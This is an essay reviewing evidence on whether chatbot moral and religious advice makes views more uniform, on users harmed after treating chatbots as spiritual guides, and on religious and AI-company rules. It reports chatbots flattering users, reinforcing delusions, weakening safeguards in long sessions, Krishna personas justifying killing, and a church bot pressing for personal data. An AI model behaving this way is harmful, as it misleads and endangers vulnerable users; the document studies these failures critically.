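The AdviceAI experiments and the Hong Kong study found that a chatbot's advice can shift people's moral judgments. In both, researchers decided which way the chatbot would push, so neither shows how a model's ordinary advice affects people. That advice would make moral views more alike only if it moved people with different views towards the same one. The Hong Kong chatbot pushed people towards the middle of the scale, but only because Teng and colleagues had instructed it to.

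### An illustration with invented numbers

A calculation shows how much it matters whether people share an adviser. Suppose moral views on some question lie along a scale with a standard deviation of 10, which in a bell-shaped distribution means about two thirds of people are within 10 points of the average. Each round of advice moves a person 30 percent of the way towards their adviser's fixed position. After five rounds, a person keeps 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, of their original view, and the other 83 percent comes from the adviser.

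If everyone has the same adviser, that 83 percent is the same for all of them. Only the remaining 17 percent differs, so the standard deviation falls to about 1.7. If each person instead has a separate adviser, drawn independently from the same distribution as the people, the 83 percent also varies, and the standard deviation is 10 × √(0.17² + 0.83²), or about 8.5.

| Rounds of advice | Spread with one shared adviser | Spread with separate advisers |
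|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 9.7 |

When each person has a separate adviser, the spread of views falls at first and then recovers. After two rounds, each person's view is a roughly equal mix of their original view and their adviser's independent one, and these mixes are less extreme than the views they combine. After ten rounds, people have almost completely adopted their advisers' views, which vary as much as people's original views did.

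The calculation assumes that nobody resists the advice, that advisers do not tailor it to the user and that nothing else influences anyone. Each assumption greatly affects the result. If people resisted by moving only 3 percent per round, a shared adviser would leave a spread of 8.6 after five rounds, but only 2.2 after fifty. If instead friends, sermons and events also pushed each person in a random direction, typically by 5 points per round, the spread would level off at about 7.

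Real chatbots fall between one shared adviser and a separate adviser for everyone. If the advisers varied 39 percent as much as people do, a figure taken from Mitic and colleagues, the spread after five rounds would be about 3.7. It would be smaller if most people used the same one or two models.

### Chatbots that adapt to the user

The assumption that advice is the same for everyone is probably the least realistic. *Recognition Without Authorization* describes research by Cheng and colleagues in which models tended to protect users' self-image and to support both sides of a moral conflict. Two sisters who quarrel over their mother's care could each ask a chatbot and be told that she is right. Such flattery is a bad quality in an adviser, but it works against homogenization. In the illustration, an adviser that always agreed with its user would leave the spread at 10, while one that took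 a position halfway between the user's current view and a shared view would reduce it to 4.4 after five rounds.

Kadous and colleagues tested how easily models give way when a simulated user pushes for a different answer, for example by insisting or by asking the model to set religion aside. When models had been told the user's faith and had first answered in line with it, they gave up at least part of that answer about one time in six. One user was a Catholic who had to make medical decisions for a dying father, and whose siblings favoured assisted dying. GPT-5.6 Terra first explained why the Church rejects assisted dying and recommended palliative care. When the user asked it to leave faith out, it said that the father's own choice carried "very great weight" under secular ethics.

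The model adapted to what this user asked for, but its second answer was also closer to the outlook that the researchers think all the models share. A model that gives way to users could therefore increase uniformity if many of them push in the same direction. The benchmark can't show whether real users do, because its simulated users always pushed away from their tradition.

Telling a chatbot about one's faith has a clearer effect. When Kadous and colleagues added one line saying that the user was a practising member of a tradition, the gap between the best-served and worst-served traditions fell from 0.55 to 0.31 points. The same model can therefore give different advice to users of different faiths, at least when they mention their religion.

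Personalization does not always protect variety, however. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared choices that people made for themselves with choices that AI agents made for them. Generic agents made somewhat more diverse choices than people did. Personal agents covered as wide a range of topics as people, but their choices were less psychologically diverse. The differences were small and the choices were not moral ones, but the results suggest that personalizing a chatbot may not keep its users distinctive.

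### Chatbots for a single tradition

A chatbot built for one tradition should preserve differences between faiths better than a general one. Kadous and colleagues approximated such a chatbot by giving the models a one-page guide to the user's tradition. The average score for Catholicism and Sunni Islam rose to 0.71, and most models yielded much less under pressure. With the guides, a Catholic and a Buddhist with the same problem would be more likely to get the different answers their traditions call for.

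But the same chatbot could reduce variety within each faith. Suppose two faiths have average views of 40 and 60 on the illustration's scale, each with a standard deviation of 10, and each has its own chatbot that gives the faith's average view. After five rounds, the averages are still 20 points apart, but the standard deviation within each faith has fallen to 1.7. The standard deviation across everyone falls only from about 14 to 10, so a survey that compared the faiths' averages or looked at the whole population could miss most of the loss of variety.

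Kadous and colleagues wrote a single guide for six families of Protestant churches, but the churches varied so much that it fitted some better than others. Answers to Lutheran dilemmas scored 0.79, while answers to Methodist ones scored 0.32. They abandoned the guide and compared what seven Protestant traditions would advise on 50 ordinary questions. All seven gave the same practical advice on 78 percent of the questions and disagreed in substance on 16 percent, including some about oaths and the use of force.

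The researchers kept only questions on which the traditions agreed, and the new guide refers users to their own church for the rest. This is a sensible way to protect variety, but it works only if users ask their church. The 78 percent figure needs caution because models from a single family wrote and classified all seven sets of answers. If those models understate differences between traditions, the Protestants would look more united than they are.

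Models also have trouble reproducing the variety within Islam. *JaleesBench* (2026) describes a test of legal reasoning across seven schools of Islamic jurisprudence. The best model answered 68 percent of questions correctly and invented material in 21 percent. A chatbot that confuses the schools can't preserve the differences between them, even if its designers want it to.

Several of the Bangladeshi Hindus whom Das and colleagues interviewed worried about losing this kind of variety. One man said that chatbots favour stories about gods in human form over philosophical traditions that see ultimate reality as formless. He objected to a chatbot presenting these stories as the whole of Hinduism, not to the stories themselves. A woman who asked ChatGPT about Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, got an answer about the much better-known god Rama. Another participant complained that AI presents one meaning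 of a Sanskrit word as definitive when the word can have several layers of meaning. These people were describing the answers they received, and the interviews don't show that participants' beliefs had become more alike.

Religions and schools have deliberately standardized belief for centuries. The Catholic Church has one official catechism for the whole world, Lutherans have the Book of Concord, and a national curriculum gives millions of children the same lessons. Many believers want a common doctrine, and a bishop might welcome a chatbot that made parishioners agree more about the Trinity. A fair test would therefore compare a church's chatbot with the classes and books it replaces, since they also make beliefs more alike.

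A catechism leaves more room for local judgment, however. It can require children to honour their parents, but a priest who knows the family has to decide whether a daughter may move her father into a care home, and two priests may decide differently. A chatbot answers the practical question too, so it could standardize decisions that a catechism leaves open. People can also read a whole catechism and argue with its wording, which they can't do with every answer a chatbot might give.

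### Variety across communities over time

No known longitudinal study measures whether moral views have become less varied as people have used chatbots. The nearest evidence is about writing. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review findings that writing style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers as language models have spread. They expect a feedback loop in which models favour common ways of writing and thinking, people absorb these, and human writing becomes more uniform.

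The loop is plausible for moral views, but changes in style are weak evidence for it. When someone lets a chatbot polish an email or pastes in its words, her writing style changes even if her beliefs stay the same.

Simulations can't fill the gap, because they are built on assumptions about how people respond to advice. But one offers a useful measure. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) models a community of scientists who can ask an AI system for the methods of their most successful colleague. In each round, it tracks the average number of decisions on which two members differ. Researchers could calculate the same figure, within and between religious communities, from surveys that have asked the same moral questions since before ChatGPT existed.

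A fall in that figure after 2022 could have causes other than chatbots, such as social media, migration or politics. If chatbots were responsible, variety should have fallen most among people who use them often, and those people's views should have moved towards the answers that chatbots give. A steady figure would not rule out an effect, because growing political division could offset a narrowing caused by chatbots.

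## Reported harms and the rules set by religious bodies and AI companies

Some people have come to obvious harm after treating a chatbot as a spiritual guide or a divine voice, whereas a gradual narrowing of moral views would be hard to notice. Journalists have reconstructed most of the known cases by interviewing the person or a relative. They rarely have medical records or a complete chat history, so it may be unclear how much the chatbot contributed, even when the harm is clear.

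### Four people who trusted a chatbot

In KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*, the Rolling Stone reporter Miles Klee describes a man who began using a chatbot in about 2023 to write messages to his wife and soon asked it philosophical questions. Within weeks, he believed that he had survived several near-death experiences, that he could save the universe, and that people were spying on him. At their last meeting, he made his wife turn off her phone before he told her his secrets, and she then broke off contact.

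Another woman told Klee that her husband in Missouri had talked with ChatGPT until he was convinced that an approaching storm was an apocalyptic event. He thought he had to save people he knew, so he drove off and disappeared. His car and a few belongings turned up months later, but he was still missing.

James, from upstate New York, used ChatGPT as a search engine before he started asking it what he calls "creative, philosophical and quasi-spiritual" questions. He became convinced that it was alive and that OpenAI was holding it captive. MinistryWatch's *Chatbots Devastated Them. Can the Church Help?* reports that he spent $900 on computer equipment to free it. Tom Millar, a 53-year-old Canadian, thought he had discovered unlimited fusion energy and a theory that unified physics, and he applied to be pope. He now describes the episode as psychosis, according to Catholic Online's *AI-Induced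 Delusions?*, which retells a report by the news agency AFP.

James and Millar provide the best evidence of what a user believed, because each describes his own past belief. The two husbands' beliefs are known only through their wives. The Missouri man's disappearance is documented, but the explanation of why he drove into the storm comes from his wife. In all four cases, the claim that the chatbot caused the belief remains an allegation.

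None of the four seems to have deferred to a chatbot on a purely moral question. The Missouri man thought he should rescue his friends, and James thought he should free a captive. Both would have been right if their factual beliefs had been true. A chatbot that carefully presented several ethical theories would not have helped either man, because they needed someone to tell them that it was an ordinary storm and that the software was not a captive.

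### Illness, long conversations and flattery

Researchers at RAND analysed 43 cases of so-called AI psychosis and identified ways that conversations with AI had reinforced delusions. Some users believed they were in contact with "the universe or a higher power", according to RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025). Reinforcing a delusion is different from starting one, and the cases have several possible explanations.

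The users may already have been ill, in which case the chatbot supplied the subject of a delusion that would have formed anyway. People declared themselves prophets long before computers existed. Klee points out that some of those affected had no diagnosis of schizophrenia or a related condition, but this is weaker evidence against illness than it seems, since everyone with such a condition has it for a while before being diagnosed. If illness explains every case, chatbots have changed the content of people's delusions without increasing the number of people who have them.

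Klee also found that the people in these cases had spent many hours with a chatbot. In 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. Long sessions could therefore be dangerous in themselves. But people entering a manic episode often sleep little and talk a great deal, so a ten-hour conversation may instead be an early symptom. Dated chat logs would help distinguish these possibilities by showing whether the strange beliefs appeared before or after the sessions became long.

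Flattery is easier to observe. Claude told a woman who talked to chatbots during her TikTok livestreams that "the world is watching and healing because of your courage." She said that both Claude and ChatGPT called her "the Oracle" because she talked to God. She has denied being delusional, so her case shows how a chatbot may address someone with religious beliefs about herself, but it is not evidence of harm. RAND's article adds that companies have strong financial reasons to make their chatbots more appealing, and people tend to like being agreed with.

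Flattery probably does more damage when people think its source knows everything. Klee says that users in these cases saw chatbots as objectively correct and as a source of all possible knowledge, which is close to Keane's comparison with oracles. Someone whose friend calls him a genius can put it down to friendship, but to these users a chatbot's agreement looks like confirmation. Joe Pierre, a psychiatrist, warns that people who use chatbots for emotional support risk "deifying" them, according to NewsNation's *People risking ‘deification’ using ChatGPT for emotional support*. Technical knowledge doesn't always protect people. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing the company's LaMDA model, said it was conscious and that he had been teaching it to meditate.

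These explanations can all apply to the same person. An illness might lead to long sessions, in which the safeguards weaken and the flattery accumulates. Researchers could not ethically assign vulnerable people to a flattering chatbot, but they could study the effects of changes that companies make anyway. For example, if a company released a less agreeable model in some countries a few months before others, researchers could compare how many people in each group of countries sought treatment for a first episode of psychosis.

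### How common such harm is

A single well-documented case can show that a kind of harm is possible and suggest warning signs, such as secrecy or a sudden sense of mission. It cannot show how often the harm occurs, because nobody writes about the cases where someone asks a chatbot whether God exists and nothing further happens. Similarly, the case of the grieving family in Chennai who found ChatGPT kinder than their guru shows that good experiences are possible, but not how common they are.

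To estimate the rate of harm, researchers need to know how many people use chatbots in a similar way. Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots. That is tens of millions of people, compared with 43 cases in RAND's analysis. But most people who are harmed never speak to a journalist or a researcher, so the true number of cases could be far higher.

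OpenAI, which is better placed to count cases, estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that would be around 630,000 people. The estimate covers every subject, not only religion, and includes people who were already ill before they used ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. But it suggests that even a slight tendency for ChatGPT to make delusions worse could affect many people.

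Adam Fenton and Chris Shannahan of Coventry University interviewed 28 religious leaders from Britain's six largest faiths and some non-denominational backgrounds. They write in Asia Times that there are no official statistics on how many people turn to chatbots for companionship and spiritual guidance. Most of the leaders thought that confusion over what is real online, together with loneliness and social fragmentation, could increase mental health problems. Their worry is informed, but it is not evidence of an increase. Simon Cross, who advises the Church of England on AI, expects local priests to be "picking up the pieces" and dealing with problems that nobody has trained them for. If he is right, parishes could supply some of the missing figures by recording how often people come to them after trouble with a chatbot.

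A CBC News reporter found that several chatbots speaking as Krishna consistently said it was acceptable to kill someone if it was one's dharma, or duty. Fenton and Shannahan sometimes got similar justifications of violence when they tried Hindu chatbots themselves. In the Bhagavad Gita, Krishna urges Arjuna to fight in a particular war, and Hindus have long debated how far that advice applies to anything else. A chatbot that applies it to a user's quarrel gives a bad interpretation while speaking as a god. The danger is clear, but Fenton and Shannahan don't describe anyone who acted on such an answer.

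Emotional dependency is a less dramatic harm but may be more common. Barone (2026), in *As people turn to AI for spiritual guidance*, covers a report on people who consult AI about relationships, morality, grief and the meaning of life, and includes experts' warnings that these people may become emotionally dependent. The warnings are consistent with Rainie and Anderson's survey, although its questions were about depending on chatbots for answers rather than for comfort.

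Dependency and undue deference can occur separately. A widower may need to talk to a chatbot every evening yet ignore its opinion on whether to forgive his son, and a woman with no attachment to any chatbot may follow one piece of harmful advice. It is also hard to show that chatbots cause dependency, because lonely people are more likely to use them. To test this, a study would have to follow people from before they started using a chatbot and compare them with equally lonely people who never did.

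### What religious bodies reserve for people

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial intelligence, addresses the belief that a chatbot is more than a machine. It says that substituting a human artefact for God is idolatry, and suggests that AI may be "even more seductive than traditional idols" because, unlike the idols in the Psalms, it can speak, or seem to. The note reserves moral responsibility for human beings and says that "wisdom of the heart", which lets people connect their decisions with the consequences, "cannot be sought from machines."

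These passages don't forbid Catholics to ask a chatbot about their faith, and the note approves of AI that helps people understand difficult ideas or directs them to sound resources. It mainly rules out handing a decision, or the blame for it, to a machine. That is a sensible response to undue deference, but it probably does little for someone in the Missouri man's position, because a person who thinks God is warning him through a chatbot doesn't think he is worshipping the chatbot.

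In February 2026 Pope Leo XIV urged the priests of Rome not to have AI write their homilies because, he said, a homily shares the preacher's faith and AI has none. In his message for World Communications Day that year, he warned against relying on AI as an all-knowing friend or an oracle. His advice about homilies fits the theory of credibility-enhancing displays. The experiment that gave one sermon two labels also suggests that congregations would care whether priests follow this advice, but there are no figures on whether priests have done so. Catholic teaching also reserves sacraments such as confession for priests, which is why Father Justin's apparent absolution caused such trouble.

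The Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee, a governing body of Sikhism, has gone further and banned generative AI that depicts the Sikh gurus and scriptures. Sikhs regard their scripture, the Guru Granth Sahib, as a living guru, so software that answers on its behalf comes close to impersonating a guru. There is limited evidence on whether the ban works. The makers of KhalsaGPT, a chatbot that answered questions about Sikhism, stopped active work on it and told The Conversation that they fully respect the committee. But they said they stopped because of the risk of inaccurate or inappropriate answers, so they might have done so without a ban.

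For Islam, the most relevant question is where a teaching comes from. In an article on Brewminate, Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at the University of Cambridge, questions whether a language model is a good medium for religious information that has to be valid and attributable. Muslims consider the Quran the direct and unaltered word of God, while a model composes its answer from many texts at once. Chaudhary's view isn't a religious ruling. The UAE Fatwa Council's restricted chatbot addresses part of his concern, because a user can in principle trace each answer to a human source.

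Other religious teachers object that there are things a machine cannot experience or do. In Fenton and Shannahan's interviews, a rabbi said that a bot can't hold the hand of someone who is dying, and a Buddhist leader said that a robot can't experience suffering. The Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda, whose talks researchers turned into an AI system, told Anis that AI may help with information and insight but "can't actually transmit spirituality." These are individuals' views, though each draws on a widely shared part of the speaker's tradition.

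How well a rule holds up as AI improves depends on the reason for it. KhalsaGPT's makers were worried about mistakes, and a more accurate model might change their minds. Software that showed exactly which scholar an answer came from would partly satisfy Chaudhary. Better software would make no difference to the rabbi at the deathbed or to the Vatican's claim about responsibility. If a religious body objects to the absence of a person but bans AI on the grounds that it makes errors, it may have to justify the ban again in a few years.

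Most religious groups have no such rules. Fenton and Shannahan found only two official interventions: the Sikh ban and the Rome Call, a 2020 Vatican initiative that brought in companies such as Microsoft and IBM. Their count leaves out *Antiqua et nova*, which would make three. Cross thinks a broad church should offer general principles rather than detailed rules, because the right answer depends on the congregation. He admits, though, that nervous congregations are asking for more specific advice.

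Detailed rules might still be useful for chatbots that churches run themselves. When Fenton asked "Apostle Stephen", the chatbot of the Redeemed Christian Church of God, which began in Nigeria, about congregations in Coventry, it repeatedly demanded his name, email address and phone number. After he refused, it led him through a prayer for salvation, then asked again. The warnings about idolatry and suffering don't cover this kind of pressure, but a rule that a church's chatbot must answer ordinary questions without collecting personal details would. The church could easily check whether the rule was working.

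Some developers offer a technical alternative to rules. Matthew Harvey Sanders runs Longbeard, a Catholic company whose robots scan old books and manuscripts in Rome to supply a chatbot called Magisterium AI, according to *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* (2026), an article in The Economist. Sanders has said that the chatbot aims at "radical fidelity" to Church teaching, and that nobody can truly achieve this with a model another company has already trained. The second claim looks too strong, because in tests by Kadous and colleagues, a one-page guide was enough to make general models' advice to Catholics much more faithful. Training a model on Church documents may reduce doctrinal errors, but people could also defer more to a chatbot that is more orthodox.

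### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec. The 2025 version told models to answer moral questions with relevant context, such as laws, social norms and different cultural views, and generally not to take a side. It made an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, which models should call wrong. It also told models to support users' ties to other people, and to respond kindly to delusional beliefs without endorsing them.

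In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency, and retired much of the detailed style guidance. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. Within limits that OpenAI sets, a model should serve what people value, and should ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what they value. The word "ordinarily" allows for exceptions. If a man tells ChatGPT to stop doubting that he is the messiah, the model has to recognise that following his instruction, though it is clear, would not serve him.

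Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, directs Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage people to think for themselves. Anthropic gives scale as one reason, since a model that nudges millions of users towards its own opinions could affect society far more than any individual could. This is the same concern as value homogenization. The constitution discourages reliance on Claude only when the person would not endorse it on reflection.

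Under the constitution, a business can give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. This protects people who might otherwise think they are talking to a human monk. It does less for the user of a Krishna app who knows she is talking to software but may still believe that the words are Krishna's. OpenAI's GPT-4o played Jesus in the confessional in Lucerne, so in 2024 at least, a developer could get a sacred persona by asking for it. The researcher Beth Singler, also quoted by Brewminate, worries about what happens when a chatbot that represents a religious leader says something profane or dangerous.

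Anthropic has also sought advice from dozens of religious scholars, including an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, in private meetings about Claude's morality held over several months. The New York Times' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026) reports that the company also argued that Claude could be conscious. Participants signed nondisclosure agreements, so the public can't compare their advice with what Anthropic did. The meetings may well have improved the rules, but confidential advice doesn't make a company answerable to any congregation. PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) describes similar efforts by other executives and reports that some experts doubt religious input can make AI morally good so simply.

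Telling people that a chatbot may be conscious could also affect how much authority they give it. In Singapore, visitors who thought robots had more of a mind doubted the robot preacher's credibility less, and James spent his money because he thought ChatGPT was alive. If Anthropic believes the possibility is real, it has a good reason not to hide it, but it would then need to find out whether saying so makes users more likely to defer.

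Evidence that any of these rules protects users is thin, and most of it comes from studies with other aims.

| What the company asks of its models | Risk it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Give several views on disputed moral questions | Undue deference, homogenization | No known test of whether users' own views stay more varied |
| Encourage users to think for themselves | Undue deference | A questioning style is not enough: the Hong Kong chatbot asked questions and still steered people |
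| Admit to being an AI | Deception | AdviceAI's users knew it was an AI and its advice still moved them |
| Do not endorse delusions | Spiritual and psychological harm | Clinicians found better replies from a newer model |

In OpenAI's 2025 report, clinicians who reviewed replies to difficult mental health conversations found 39 percent fewer undesirable ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This is real progress in what the model writes, but it doesn't show that fewer users came to harm. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome because it was reporting on its own product. Independent researchers could repeat the comparison with conversations that last for hours, where OpenAI has said its safeguards are weaker.

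Companies could also measure success differently. A Quaker elder who works on AI for the British government told Fenton and Shannahan that his unit judges its public chatbots by how little of people's time they take. That would be a poor measure for a chatbot that comforts the bereaved, since hurrying them would be unkind. For chatbots that give moral advice, a company could count how many users went on to talk to someone they know.

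### Whether a company can be neutral

Critics object that a company takes a moral position when it tells its model to stay neutral. Suppose a Catholic mother who believes baptism is a duty to God asks a chatbot whether to have her baby baptised when her husband is against it. A balanced answer might treat this as a disagreement between conflicting preferences and suggest a compromise, which would reject her belief without saying so. The same objection applies to models that rarely mention religion, because leaving religion out makes a secular outlook the default.

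Leo states this view in general terms in his 2026 encyclical. According to Vatican News' *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'*, he holds that technology is not inherently evil but is never neutral, because it takes on the character of those who design, fund, regulate and use it. The 2025 Model Spec supports his claim about neutrality. OpenAI had to decide which questions were open to reasonable disagreement and which involved violations of human rights, and there is no neutral way to draw that line. People disagree, for example, about whether abortion is a human right or a human rights violation.

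One reply is that models should be calibrated about when to bring up religion. Axios reports that researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities, who built the AllFaith benchmark, want a model to recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. The mother's question mentions baptism, so the model should explain what her Church teaches about it. It has much less reason to bring up faith when a user asks about a rude colleague. All four universities have religious roots, and a secular group might set the threshold elsewhere. Calibration is therefore an improvement, but someone still has to make a moral judgment about where the threshold should be.

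Companies can also reply that neutrality limits their own power. If OpenAI told ChatGPT to argue for its executives' view of euthanasia, the company could influence more people than any bishop. Declining to do so is a moral choice, but people who disagree about euthanasia can all have reason to prefer it. This is a good defence of restraint on disputed questions, but it doesn't justify a company's claim that its model has no moral outlook. The tests in which different models shared priorities suggest that models do have one.

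Restraint also has to look fair to people on both sides. Researchers could show the answer about baptism to devout Catholics and committed atheists, and ask each group whether the answer states their view accurately and treats it fairly. If only the atheists were satisfied, the company would know that the answer favored the atheist view.
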